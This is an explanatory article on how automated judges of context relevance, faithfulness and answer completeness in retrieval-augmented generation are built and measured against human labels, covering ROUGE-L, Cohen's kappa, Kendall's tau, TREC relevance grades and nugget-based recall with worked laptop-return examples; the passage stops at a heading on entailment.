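# Automated judges of relevance and faithfulness in retrieval-augmented generation

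## What is judged, and how a judge is compared with people

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions using a chosen collection of documents rather than its training alone. When someone asks a question, a component called the retriever searches the collection, which may be a shop's policy pages or the whole web, and returns a handful of passages, called the context. A language model then receives the question and the context and writes an answer. Meta AI introduced the method in 2020, and companies now use it for customer support, search and question answering.

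The retriever may fetch passages that are irrelevant to the question, and the model may misread or ignore good passages or add information they don't contain. Developers want to know how often each of these happens, and many now use an automated judge, which is software that takes the question, the retrieved passages and the answer and returns a verdict. The judge also needs testing, because its scores are useful only if careful human readers would mostly have reached the same verdicts.

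Suppose a customer asks a shop's assistant how long they have to return a laptop. The retriever fetches this passage: "Customers may return electronics within 30 days with a receipt. Opened software is not refundable." The table lists five answers the model might write. For answer E, the retriever has instead fetched last year's version of the page, which gave 45 days.

| | Answer | Does the context support it? | Does it address the question? | Is it true today? |
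|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | You can return a laptop within 30 days with a receipt. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | You can return a laptop within 30 days with a receipt, and shipping is free. | In part | Yes | Shipping unknown |
| C | Opened software is not refundable. | Yes | No | Yes |
| D | You can return a laptop within 14 days with a receipt. | No, it contradicts it | Yes | No |
| E | You can return a laptop within 45 days with a receipt. | Yes (old page) | Yes | No |

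In both A and E, the answer matches the context it came from, so a judge given only the question, context and answer cannot distinguish the true answer from the false one.

### Why overlap with a reference answer is a poor measure

The older way to score an answer, and still the usual one, is to count the words it shares with a reference answer written by hand. Brown, Roman and Devereux (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, reviewed 128 highly cited RAG studies and found that accuracy and word-overlap scores dominated. About a third of the studies used human ratings, and only a handful used a language model as a judge.

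A common overlap score is ROUGE-L. It finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed, and in its simplest form divides the length of that series by the length of the reference:

ROUGE-L = (words in the longest common series) / (words in the reference)

If answer A, which has 11 words, is the reference, answer D shares 10 of them and scores 0.91, although it gives the customer the wrong deadline. Answer E also scores 0.91. Answer B contains the whole reference and scores 1.0, despite its added claim about free shipping. A correct answer in other words, "Thirty days, provided the customer has kept proof of purchase", shares only the word "days" and scores 0.09. A variant of ROUGE-L also penalises extra words, but this hardly helps, because B drops to 0.85, below the incorrect D.

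The same faults appear in real data. *Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models* (2021) looked at pairs of answers with no words in common. Two other overlap scores, BLEU and word-level F1, are zero for every such pair, and ROUGE-L correlated only very weakly with human judgement. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that a model's wrong answer, "23 episodes", scored fairly high against the reference "24 episodes", while a full sentence giving the right year for *Pride and Prejudice* scored low because the reference was just "1813".

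Much of the error in overlap scores comes from the length of the answers. In the same study, the open model Mistral-7B answered questions that people had typed into Google. ROUGE-L scored 7.8% of its answers as correct, while a language model asked to compare meanings scored 39.0% as correct. When the researchers added a few examples of terse answers to the prompt, the ROUGE-L figure rose to 20.9% and the language model's figure fell to 35.8%. Mistral had learned the format but no new facts. For a Llama model prompted in the same way, the two figures were 28.1% and 29.2%. Overlap works better when answers are only a word or two long, but RAG systems mostly write sentences and paragraphs.

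Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, found that text that doesn't answer the question can outscore a RAG system's paragraph-length answers on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer. On their test set, copying the question out five times scored 16.9 out of 100, against 14.1 for a RAG system. Their own system outscored the longest human-written reference answers, yet human raters preferred those references by 68% to 14%. When they replaced the retrieved passages with random ones from Wikipedia, the score changed only from 24.4 to 24.2. Comparing an answer with a reference does not involve the retrieved passages, so it cannot show whether the system used them.

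*A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2023) compared 12 automatic metrics with expert preferences. None reliably matched the experts' preferences on overall quality, though a few showed promise on narrower aspects such as coherence.

### What human assessment costs

People can read the context, and they remain the obvious choice for judging a single version of a system. Their drawback is cost, which depends heavily on what they have to check. For *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) paid crowd workers to compare pairs of answers on qualities such as coverage and coherence. One judgement took about 0.6 minutes and cost 6 cents. Five workers judged each pair, so a dependable label cost 30 cents. That is cheap, but the study left out factual correctness and consistency with the sources,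 because both require closely comparing the answer with its documents. Xu and colleagues hired experts who did weigh factual accuracy. These experts needed 15 to 30 minutes per question, and 260 judgements cost $845.

Even in a well-supported evaluation, people can check only part of the material. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of shared tests for search systems, invited teams to submit RAG systems in 2024 and had people check whether cited passages supported the answers. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers received 146 sets of answers but had the resources to assess only 45, on 36 of the 301 questions. A sentence could cite up to 20 passages, but the assessors read only the first. The work still required about 10,900 human labels. In a much smaller study, *Controlled Retrieval-augmented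 Context Evaluation for Long-form RAG* (2025) reports that three annotators each spent 6 to 9 hours to cover 30 generated reports and 226 ratings of passages.

Whenever developers change the retriever, the way they cut documents into passages, or the instructions to the language model, the system produces new answers that nobody has labelled. Three retrievers, four passage lengths and three prompts make 36 versions, which produce 7,200 answers to 200 test questions. At two minutes each, the time Krishna and colleagues' annotators reported for a pair of answers, one round of reading takes 240 hours. *RAGXplain* (2025) puts automated scoring at about $3.50 for 500 answers, with seven calls to a language model for each, so the same round would cost around $50 and finish the same day. The savings make automated scoring attractive, but they do not show whether its verdicts are any good.

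### Three questions and two kinds of judge

Most automated judges assess some version of three properties. Context relevance is whether the retrieved passages bear on the question. Faithfulness, sometimes called groundedness, is whether the context supports everything the answer asserts. Answer relevance is whether the answer addresses the question, true or not. Snowflake's *Eval-Guided Optimization of LLM Judges for the RAG Triad* traces this trio to 2023 and the open-source evaluation project TruLens. The trio is useful because a low score points to the kind of failure. Answer C fails only on answer relevance, B and D fail on faithfulness, and E passes all three. A retriever that returned the shop's opening hours would fail on context relevance before the model generated an answer.

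The labels are not always used in the same way. *The RAT* (2026) prints the instructions for its two judges. The passage judge must decide whether the passages are sufficient to answer the question, which is a stricter test than whether they bear on it. The answer judge assesses relevance but is told to consider whether the answer gives only correct information from the documents, so answer B could fail the relevance test because of its claim about free shipping.

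The judge is usually either a trained classifier or a prompted language model. Developers fit a trained classifier on labelled examples so that it outputs the verdict directly. *ARES* (Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues, 2023) trains three small classifiers, one for each question. A prompted judge, like those in *The RAT*, is a general language model with written instructions and no special training.

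To test either kind, researchers have people label the same items. In *ragR* (2026), a typical example, two annotators rate the same passages and answers that the automated judge has scored. They use the same written definitions and see only what their workbook displays. Researchers then measure the judge against these human ratings, called gold labels.

### Agreement on single answers

Suppose a person and an automated judge have each marked the same 200 answers as faithful or unfaithful.

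| | Human: faithful | Human: unfaithful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: faithful | 148 | 20 | 168 |
| Judge: unfaithful | 8 | 24 | 32 |
| Total | 156 | 44 | 200 |

The judge and the human agree on 148 + 24 = 172 of the 200 answers, a raw agreement of 86%. A judge that marked every answer faithful without reading any of them would still agree with the human 78% of the time, because the human found 156 of the 200 faithful.

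Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement, p_o, subtracts the agreement p_e that two raters would reach by luck if each kept to their own overall rate of "faithful" verdicts, and divides by the largest gain over luck that was possible:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here the human marks 78% of answers faithful and the judge 84%. By chance, they would both choose "faithful" 0.78 × 0.84 = 65.5% of the time and both choose "unfaithful" 0.22 × 0.16 = 3.5% of the time, so p_e is about 0.69. Kappa is then (0.86 − 0.69) / (1 − 0.69), or about 0.55. For the judge that always answers "faithful", observed and chance agreement are both 0.78, so kappa is 0. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and negative values mean less agreement than expected by chance. People seldom reach 1 with each other, and Brown and colleagues note that agreement between human raters of RAG answers is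 frequently below 0.7.

Published papers often report only the raw percentage agreement. *FAIR-RAG* (2025) had one expert check 300 of its judge's yes-or-no verdicts on whether answers were correct, found 90% agreement, and concluded that the judge was a reliable proxy for human evaluation. That may be true, but the percentage alone does not determine kappa, which would be 0.80 if the expert and judge each marked half the answers correct and 0.44 if each marked nine in ten correct.

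Kappa treats both kinds of error alike, and in practice they are rarely equally bad. The 20 answers that only the judge passed are unsupported statements on their way to a customer; the 8 that only the human passed are good answers flagged for nothing. Precision and recall keep the two apart. Precision is the share of the judge's positive verdicts that the human shares. Recall is the share of the human's positive verdicts that the judge finds. F1 combines them as their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which stays low if either is low. (The F1 used to score word overlap is the same formula applied to words.)

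Much hangs on which verdict counts as positive:

| Positive verdict | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 148/168 = 0.88 | 148/156 = 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Unfaithful | 24/32 = 0.75 | 24/44 = 0.55 | 0.63 |

Both rows describe the same judge on the same answers. Its performance looks excellent in the first row, but the second shows that it misses nearly half of the unfaithful answers, which are presumably the ones it was meant to catch. The do-nothing judge also does well by the first row's measure, with an F1 of 0.88, even though it finds no unfaithful answers.

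Reducing one kind of error in a faithfulness judge does not necessarily reduce the other. Snowflake reported that, on a benchmark of about 11,000 examples, revising its own judge's instructions cut the number of unsupported statements it wrongly passed from 2,504 to 1,088, but the number of supported statements it wrongly rejected rose from 561 to 624. With "supported" as the positive verdict, precision rose from 0.62 to 0.78 and recall fell from 0.88 to 0.85.

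### Agreement on which system is better

A developer choosing between systems may care only about whether the judge ranks them in the right order, not about any single verdict. Kendall's tau is the usual measure of this. It equals the number of pairs of systems that the human and the judge order the same way minus the number they order in opposite ways, all divided by the total number of pairs.

Suppose human labels rank four systems P, Q, R, S, and the judge ranks them P, R, Q, S. Four systems make six pairs. The two rankings agree on five pairs and disagree on Q and R, so Kendall's tau is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. Identical orders give 1 and a complete reversal gives −1. With so few systems the measure is coarse. Each pair ranked differently lowers tau by a third of a point, whether the two systems were far apart or almost tied. Saad-Falcon and colleagues count a tau above 0.9 as success and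 rank nine systems in their main test. Nine systems make 36 pairs, so a judge that disagrees with the human ranking on one pair scores 0.94 and passes, while one that disagrees on two scores 0.89 and fails.

A judge can rank systems much as people do and still often disagree with them about single answers. The judge in the 200-answer table passes 84% of answers where the human passes 78%. If it were six points too generous to every system, it would rank the systems exactly as the human does, and tau would be 1, however many single verdicts were wrong. Something similar happened at TREC, where Thakur and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with human assessors who chose between full, partial and no support. The two gave the same label 56% of the time. The published label counts imply about 34% agreement by chance, which makes kappa roughly 0.33. Yet the tau between their rankings of the 45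 sets of answers was above 0.79, so they disagreed on the order of only about one pair in ten. Such a judge would probably be good enough for a team picking the best of several systems, but it would not be good enough for a shop that wants to stop answer D before the customer reads it.

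## Relevance of a passage and of an answer

Agreement figures are informative only if the person and the judge used the same definition of relevance, and often they didn't. One assessor may call a passage relevant because it is about returning laptops, another because it gives the return period, and another because it contains everything the answer needs. All three definitions are reasonable, but they can lead to different labels for the same passage.

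### On topic, relevant, useful or sufficient

A passage is on topic if it is about the same subject as the question. "The service desk on the ground floor takes laptop returns" is on topic for a customer who asks how long they have to return a laptop, but nobody could answer the question from it. Context relevance also requires the passage to contain some information that belongs in a correct answer or is needed to reach one.

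Usefulness depends on who is reading. *Beyond Relevance* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to William Cooper, who in 1971 distinguished information on the subject of a query from information that helps the person asking. Search researchers mostly settled for judging whether a passage was on the subject, because assessors can label that without knowing the asker's situation. Usefulness is easier to measure in a RAG system because the immediate reader is a language model, and developers can compare its answers with and without the passage.

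Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, turn that comparison into a definition. For a passage d, a model L and a question q:

u(d; L, q) = Acc(L(q, d)) − Acc(L(q, ∅))

The first term is the accuracy of the answer the model writes with the passage, and the second is the accuracy of the answer it writes with no passage. An answer counts as accurate if it contains an accepted answer. On a single question each term is 0 or 1, so the usefulness u is 1 when the passage turns a wrong answer into a right one, −1 when it turns a right answer into a wrong one, and 0 otherwise.

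The researchers labelled passages in this way for four open models. Each model answered best with the passages that had helped it before, which the selection method almost guarantees. Evidence chosen by people often came second, ahead of passages that had helped a different model, which is a more informative result. The models were also poor at picking useful passages, and answered better with a stronger model's picks than with their own.

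Usefulness has drawbacks as a gold label, though. If the model guesses 30 days without any help, the shop's policy passage doesn't change the answer and scores 0, even though the shop wants the answer to be based on it. Zhang, Bi and colleagues acknowledge that passages also serve as evidence and that their measure leaves this out. The labels may also become outdated whenever a developer changes the model that writes the answers. Context relevance has neither problem, so it is the better property for people to label.

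Sufficiency is a property of the whole context rather than of one passage. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a context sufficient if there is a plausible answer to the question given the information in it. A plausible answer is one of the right kind, such as a place for a question about someone's birthplace, and it need not be true. Last year's policy page, with its 45 days, is therefore sufficient for the laptop question. This definition lets a judge decide sufficiency from the question and the context, without a reference answer.

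The examples are stricter than the definition. In one, a context that says only that Ali lives in Paris is insufficient for answering which country Ali lives in. "France" is a plausible answer, but Ali might live in Paris, Texas. Adding a sentence about Ali taking a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient. The reader may combine facts from several places, but the links have to be in the text. For example, Bob's mother being born in New York doesn't establish that Bob was, unless the context adds that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born there. The working standard seems to be that a careful reader could give a definite answer.

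A prompted judge can apply this standard fairly well. Joren and colleagues labelled 115 deliberately difficult pairs of question and context. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example in its prompt, agreed with their labels on 93% of the pairs. Checking whether the context contains the reference answer, which requires having one, agreed on 81%. With so few pairs, the judge's true accuracy could easily be a few points higher or lower.

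The leading models of 2024 answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the judge had marked the context insufficient. Some of these answers were correct by chance on yes-or-no questions, and some came from what the models had learned in training. In other cases the context supplied one missing step and the model's training supplied the rest, so the passages were relevant and useful without being sufficient.

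### Hard cases

The differences show up most clearly in cases where a quick reader might hesitate.

| Question | Context | On topic? | Relevant? | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long do I have to return a laptop? | "The service desk on the ground floor takes laptop returns." | Yes | No | No |
| How long do I have to return a laptop, and who pays the postage? | "Customers may return electronics within 30 days with a receipt." | Yes | Yes | No |
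| How long do I have to return a laptop? | "Laptops are class B goods." | Barely | Yes, if the shop sets return periods by class | No |
| How long do I have to return a laptop? | "Laptops are class B goods." "Customers may return class B goods within 30 days." | Yes | Yes, both | Yes |

A judge that reads passages one at a time will probably reject the passage about class B goods, because it doesn't mention returns. The usefulness formula has the same weakness. Neither passage alone gives the return period for a laptop, so each may score 0 although the pair scores 1. Conversely, a second copy of the policy page is relevant by itself but adds nothing to the first. Zhang, Tang and colleagues call this dependence on the other passages context-dependent utility, and note that most existing methods don't account for it. Judging all the passages together solves the problem, but a single verdict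 on the whole set doesn't show the developer which passages to drop.

Completeness is related to answer relevance but stricter, since it requires an answer to contain everything a good answer should. The two are nearly the same for a question about a single fact. When a question asks about both the return period and the postage, "You have 30 days" is relevant but incomplete.

A correct refusal is harder to classify. Suppose the retriever has fetched only the shop's opening hours, and the model writes, "These pages don't give a return period for laptops." A judge that looks for a return period will mark this irrelevant, even though no better answer is possible from that context. A judge that accepts any reply on the subject will pass it, but will also pass the same refusal when the context included the 30-day passage and the model didn't use it. The judge therefore has to check whether the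 context was sufficient. A refusal is correct when the context was insufficient and wrong otherwise, which is also how Joren and colleagues describe the ideal system.

Retrieval already makes models less willing to refuse. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84% of questions without retrieved passages and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 19%. Some of that drop is desirable, because retrieval is meant to help models answer more questions. But when the context was insufficient, the models still often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. A judge that counts every refusal as irrelevant would reward developers for making such wrong answers more common.

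### Grading passages at TREC

A yes-or-no label treats a passage that gives the exact answer like one that mentions it in passing. TREC assessors therefore often use grades. In TREC's Deep Learning tracks, which began in 2019, the scale runs from 0 to 3:

- 0: the passage has nothing to do with the query.
- 1: it seems related but doesn't answer the query.
- 2: it has some answer, perhaps unclear or buried in other material.
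- 3: it is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer.

A passage that is only on topic scores 1, and a relevant one scores at least 2. *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (Farzi and Dietz, 2025) prints instructions that the judge should imagine writing an answer and give the passage at least a 2 if any of its information would go into that answer. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues) describes a track on writing reports from news in four languages. Assessors there could mark a document as merely topical, but such documents earned 0 points, the same as irrelevant ones. A valuable document earned 1 point, and one with information fit for a report's opening paragraph earned 3.

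Grades affect the scores used to rank retrievers. The usual score is normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG). A common version divides each passage's grade by log₂(rank + 1), adds up the results, and divides this sum by the sum for the best possible order. If a retriever puts a passage of grade 2 first and one of grade 4 second, the sum is 2/1 + 4/1.585 = 4.52. The reverse order, which is the best possible, gives 4/1 + 2/1.585 = 5.26, so nDCG is 4.52/5.26 = 0.86.

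The Deep Learning scale suits short queries. For its 2025 RAG track, TREC switched to requests of several sentences, and a single passage can hardly contain "the exact answer" to such a request. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) report that assessors instead grade each passage by how many parts of the request it covers. Two OpenAI models split the request into parts, and people check and edit the list before the grading.

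| Grade | Name | Parts of the request covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant | None; the passage is unrelated |
| 1 | Related | None; general information only |
| 2 | Relevant | One |
| 3 | Highly relevant | Two or three |
| 4 | Perfectly relevant | Four or more |

One request, which has nine parts, asks about the impact of sports on society, including athletes' pay, inclusion, culture and business, and about how equipment, training and mindset shape athletes and the popularity of different sports. Document A, from an essay on sport as a mirror of society, covers only the societal impact and gets a 2. Document B discusses college scholarships, racial integration and the business of sport. The organisers credit it with four parts (popularity, business, pay and societal impact) and give it a 4. They don't credit it with inclusion, although it names several players who broke racial barriers.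 Crediting inclusion wouldn't have changed the grade here, but it would have if the document had been credited with only three other parts.

Counting parts makes a grade easier to check than an overall impression, since an assessor can point to each part. The names of the grades can mislead, however. Document B is "perfectly relevant" with only four of the nine parts, and no passage could be perfectly relevant to a request with only three parts. High grades also don't establish that the context is sufficient, since a retriever could return ten passages with a grade of 4 that all cover the same four parts and leave out equipment and training.

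The track also instructs its automated judges to lower a passage's grade by one if it contains some unrelated material and by two if it contains a lot. A passage that fully answers two parts but contains a lot of unrelated material could therefore drop from 3 to 1, the same grade as a passage that answers none.

### Measuring completeness with nuggets

Completeness calls for a similar list, this time of the facts a good answer should contain. TREC introduced the method in 2003 and calls the facts nuggets. At first assessors did all the work by hand. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, present AutoNuggetizer, which hands the steps to a language model, in their case OpenAI's GPT-4o:

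1. Collect the passages with a relevance grade of at least 1. The grades come from human assessors or, in the fully automatic version, from a prompted judge called UMBRELA.
2. The model goes through the passages and keeps revising a list of facts of at most 12 words each. The list may hold up to 30 facts, with the most important first.
3. The model marks each fact as vital, meaning that a good answer must contain it, or okay, meaning worthwhile but not essential. The program keeps the top 20.
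4. For each answer under test, the model decides whether the answer contains each nugget fully, partly or not at all. It is supposed to compare meanings, so the wording may differ.
5. The program computes the score.

The main score is strict vital recall:

strict vital recall = (vital nuggets fully present in the answer) / (all vital nuggets)

One TREC question asked how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade, which carried enslaved Africans across the Atlantic. The table shows five of the nuggets and the model's verdicts on one answer.

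| What African rulers did | Importance | In the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Captured people and sold them to Europeans as slaves | Vital | Fully |
| Waged wars to capture more slaves | Vital | No |
| Exchanged slaves for firearms | Vital | Partly |
| Played a crucial part in the trade's scale | Vital | Fully |
| Increased slavery within Africa through the trade | Okay | Partly |

Two of the four vital nuggets are fully present, so strict vital recall over this sample is 2/4 = 0.50. The partial match on firearms gets no credit; with half credit, the score would be 0.63. The okay nugget doesn't count.

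The score measures only recall, so the answer could add several false statements and still score 0.50. The nuggets come from relevant passages across the whole collection, not just the passages given to the writer model, so a low score may mean that the retriever missed a passage rather than that the model left something out.

For 2025 the track added a coarser measure, which maps each nugget to a part of the request and counts a part as covered if the answer fully contains at least one of its nuggets. Upadhyay and colleagues report that when people edited the nuggets and matched them to answers, the best system covered 70% of the parts but only 39% of the vital nuggets.

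A short statement can be a poor test when an answer may be more or less exact. *On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports* (Mayfield, McNamee and colleagues, 2024) presents ARGUE, a method for scoring long reports. In ARGUE, each nugget is a question with a list of accepted answers. In the paper's example, a reporter wants to know how *Avatar* and *Avengers: Endgame* traded the title of highest-grossing film. One nugget asks when *Avatar* regained it, and accepts "2021", "March 2021" or "March 13, 2021". The list includes the exact dates so that a checker can tell a more precise right answer from a wrong one.

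ARGUE also links each accepted answer to the documents that contain it, and a sentence gets credit for the nugget only if it cites one of them. The sample report has 16 sentences and answers three of the five questions, so its recall is 3/5 = 0.6. Three sentences about the re-release of *Avatar* in China count as one nugget. The report does not include when *Avatar* first took the title or when it regained it.

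Writing nuggets as questions lets the scoring credit a correct refusal. If a request explicitly asks for something the collection doesn't contain, the assessor can write a nugget for its absence. As *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) also notes in its summary of ARGUE, a report can then earn credit for stating that the question has no answer in the collection. A false claim of absence loses credit. Absence is judged against the collection rather than the retrieved context, so if the retriever missed the right document, a writer model that truthfully reports finding nothing is still penalised. This is unfair to the writer model, although it is a fair way to score the whole system.

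### Who should write the list

The score can only be as good as the list, and Pradeep and colleagues compared three ways of making the list for the 2024 track. Whenever people took part, they worked from passages that human assessors had already graded.

| Who writes the nuggets | Human time per question | Nuggets per question | Marked vital |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | About 2.5 hours | 13.7 | 59% |
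| Model drafts, people edit | About 1 hour | 14.1 | 61% |
| Model | None | 18.7 | 73% |

At these rates, lists for 200 test questions would take people about 500 hours to write or 200 hours to edit. They only have to do this work once, because the same lists can be used to score every later version of the system.

The model's lists are longer, and the model marks more of each list as vital. On the 20 questions where people wrote lists from scratch, the human lists average about 8 vital nuggets and the model's about 13. A system limited to 400 words therefore has more to fit in with the model's lists, and scores from the two kinds of list aren't directly comparable.

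The gap can be far larger. In the trial run of the news-report track, assessors highlighted useful passages and a model turned them into question-and-answer nuggets, an average of 146 per request. Lawrie and colleagues report an average of 16 in the main test, where assessors wrote the questions themselves. The requests were different, but the ninefold difference suggests that the model included whatever was in the passages instead of selecting what the report should cover, as the assessors did.

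That choice is a matter of judgement, and Mayfield and colleagues treat nuggets as opinion rather than fact, much as TREC has long treated relevance. They recommend that the assessor who writes the request also make the later judgements about it. They advise against penalising a well-cited sentence that matches no nugget, since another assessor might have listed its content as a nugget. They also insist that people create the list, partly to avoid circularity, where the evaluation favours systems that resemble the model it relies on.

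Editing a model's draft may be a sensible compromise, but people who see a suggestion first tend to stay close to it, an effect called anchoring. Pradeep and colleagues argue that spending an hour per question shows careful thought rather than rubber-stamping, though they allow that the drafts may have anchored the editors. Time spent is weak evidence of independence. In their published samples for the slave-trade question, one vital nugget appears word for word in both the model's draft and the edited list, but the editors also made changes, including separate nuggets for the sale of war captives, criminals and debtors. Editors can catch errors in the list, but they may be less likely to notice what the model left out.

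Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, proposes reversing the order. An expert first reads answers from several systems, with the systems' names hidden, and highlights what matters or writes a note, for example about crime rising with the popularity of avocados in Mexico. A model then rewrites the note as a clear question, which the expert can edit. The tool shows which answers would match the new nugget, so the expert can fix a question that is too narrow or too broad. The expert also marks each nugget as something an answer must have, should have or should avoid. The "avoid" category makes it possible to penalise known errors, which strict vital recall can't do.

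This protects the expert's first impression from the model's suggestions, but an expert who works from the systems' answers may never think of a fact that every system missed. In the final stage, the expert checks whether the ranking of systems fits their own impression and may adjust the category weights, which could make the list confirm what they already believed. The tool is a prototype, and Dietz reports no measurements of the time it saves or the quality of its lists.

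Other researchers are moving towards more automation. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) automates the writing of question-and-answer nuggets, because earlier software for ARGUE still depended on lists made by hand. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* used a simpler method, which is possible where reference material already exists, and had a model write a question for each claim in its reference data. If a developer has some expert time available, it is probably best used to decide what belongs on the list. A model can then do the matching, which has to be repeated for every new version of the system.

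### Splitting relevance into criteria

Nuggets and parts of a request are specific to one question, but relevance can also be split into general criteria that apply to every question. Farzi gives three reasons to do this. When a model is prompted for one overall grade, small changes in the prompt's wording can change the result. A single grade also doesn't show the reason for the verdict, and models tend to mix up different aspects of relevance.

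The method uses five prompts. Four of them each ask for a grade from 0 to 3 on one criterion:

- Exactness: how precisely the passage answers the query.
- Coverage: how much of the passage is about the query and related topics.
- Topicality: whether the passage is about the whole query and not just one word of it.
- Contextual fit: whether the passage gives relevant background.

In the fifth prompt, the model receives the query, the passage and the four grades, and assigns a final grade from 0 to 3. A simpler version adds up the four grades and converts the total: 10–12 becomes 3, 7–9 becomes 2, 5–6 becomes 1, and anything lower becomes 0.

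One test query is whether larger lobsters get tougher when cooked. A passage about overcooked lobster tails turning chewy gets 1 for exactness and 2 for everything else. A passage comparing the meat of the tail, claws and knuckle gets 2 for topicality and 1 for everything else. The final grades are 2 and 1, the same as a human assessor's. Yet neither passage covers size, so both should arguably get a final grade of 1 under the wording of the scale. This problem is visible in the criterion scores, since both passages get 1 for exactness. But the scores don't show why the model gave each grade, and the explanations printed beside the example were written by hand afterwards.

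To test the method, Farzi ranked retrieval systems from three years of TREC by nDCG, once with human grades and once with the model's. The table gives Kendall's tau between the two rankings for the four criteria and for UMBRELA, in which the model gives a single overall grade.

| Judge model | Method | 2019 | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-large (small) | Four criteria | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
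| FLAN-T5-large (small) | One overall grade | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3 8B | Four criteria | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3 8B | One overall grade | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Four criteria | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | One overall grade | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Splitting relevance into four criteria helps the smallest model a lot but barely helps the two larger ones. Even the 70B model is far weaker than the best models of 2026, so a developer using those should probably expect little gain in ranking accuracy. All four criteria may not be necessary. With Llama 3 8B on the 2023 data, topicality alone reached 0.955, compared with 0.952 for all four. On the 2020 data, each of the other three criteria alone beat the full set. No single criterion was best in every test, so using all four may protect against choosing a bad one. However, with Llama 3 8B the method took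 more than five times as long as UMBRELA.

The grades for individual passages were much less reliable than the rankings. The Llama 3 8B judge gave the same grade as the human assessor to 39% of 4,412 passages from the 2023 data. It gave a 2 or a 3 to 60% of the passages, while people gave those grades to 27%. It also gave at least a 2 to about 41% of the passages that people had marked as having nothing to do with the query. A developer could use these grades to choose between retrievers, but not to decide which passages to keep out of the context.

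The weakness may lie in the criteria. A score of 2 is described as "Fairly relevant / Adequately addresses the criterion", which leaves the model nearly as much room to grade generously as one overall grade does. A person can check the answer to a narrower question, such as whether a passage gives the return period for a laptop, in seconds, but someone first has to work out which questions to ask.

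## Faithfulness, correctness and citation support

A relevance judge starts from the question, whereas a faithfulness judge compares the answer with the context and passes the answer if the context supports every claim in it. Faithfulness is easy to confuse with three other properties, each of which is judged by comparing the answer with something else.

| Property | What the judge compares |
|---|---|
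| Faithfulness | The answer and the whole context |
| Correctness | The answer and the facts |
| Answer relevance | The answer and the question |
| Citation support | One sentence and the passage it cites |

### Faithful but false, true but unfaithful

Answer E in the laptop example is faithful but false, because it takes its 45 days from last year's page. An answer can also be true but unfaithful. Suppose the retriever fetches the old page again, but the model learned the current policy in training and writes, "You can return a laptop within 30 days with a receipt." This matches answer A word for word and is still true, but it is now unfaithful because it contradicts the context. Judging faithfulness therefore requires reading the context as well as the answer.

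*FaithBench* (2024), a collection of summaries with errors marked, treats such cases the same way. If a passage states that water smells, the claim that water is odourless counts as a hallucination, even though it is true.

Even if the answer is true, the shop has reasons to care how the model produced it. A model that overrides the page may still answer "30 days" after the shop changes its policy and updates the page. A faithful but false answer comes from a fault in the document collection, which a better writer model won't fix. *RAGVUE* (Murugaraj, Lamsiyah and Theobald, 2026), a toolkit for diagnosing RAG systems, draws the same distinction between true answers without support and answers based on outdated evidence.

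Unfaithful statements are often false, but not always. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), people checked one-sentence summaries against the source article and then against outside sources such as Wikipedia. For one model, 26.9% of summaries were faithful and another 7.8% were unfaithful but true, so about one in nine of its unfaithful summaries was true.

The vocabulary often causes confusion. "Hallucination" can mean a false statement or an unfaithful one. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) found that some researchers measure "factuality" against world knowledge and others against the source text. In the second usage, factuality means the same as faithfulness.

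### The "according to" test

The most careful definition comes from Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. They call a sentence "attributable to identified sources" if it meets four conditions:

1. The system supplies the sentence together with some source passages, P.
2. A reader can understand the sentence, given the conversation so far.
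3. Its full meaning is a statement, not a question or a command.
4. An ordinary reader would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to P, s" is accurate, where s is the full meaning of the sentence.

An answer's meaning can depend on the question. "30 days, with a receipt" isn't a complete statement, but after the customer's question it clearly means that the customer can return a laptop within 30 days with a receipt, so the judge checks that full statement. In the paper's example, "he was 25 years old" becomes a statement about George Harrison's age when *Wonderwall Music* came out.

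Rashkin and colleagues had raters decide whether an answer was understandable before showing them the source. Otherwise, a rater might use the source to work out what a vague "it" referred to, and accept a sentence that a user couldn't understand.

An answer fails the test if it adds even a small detail that the document doesn't support. If the document says the New York subway opened in 1904, "late 1904" fails. But raters had to ignore whether the source was trustworthy and whether the answer was relevant to the question, so answers C and E both pass. The researchers wanted to measure attribution separately and leave the other qualities to other tests, as most RAG evaluations now do.

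### Entailment

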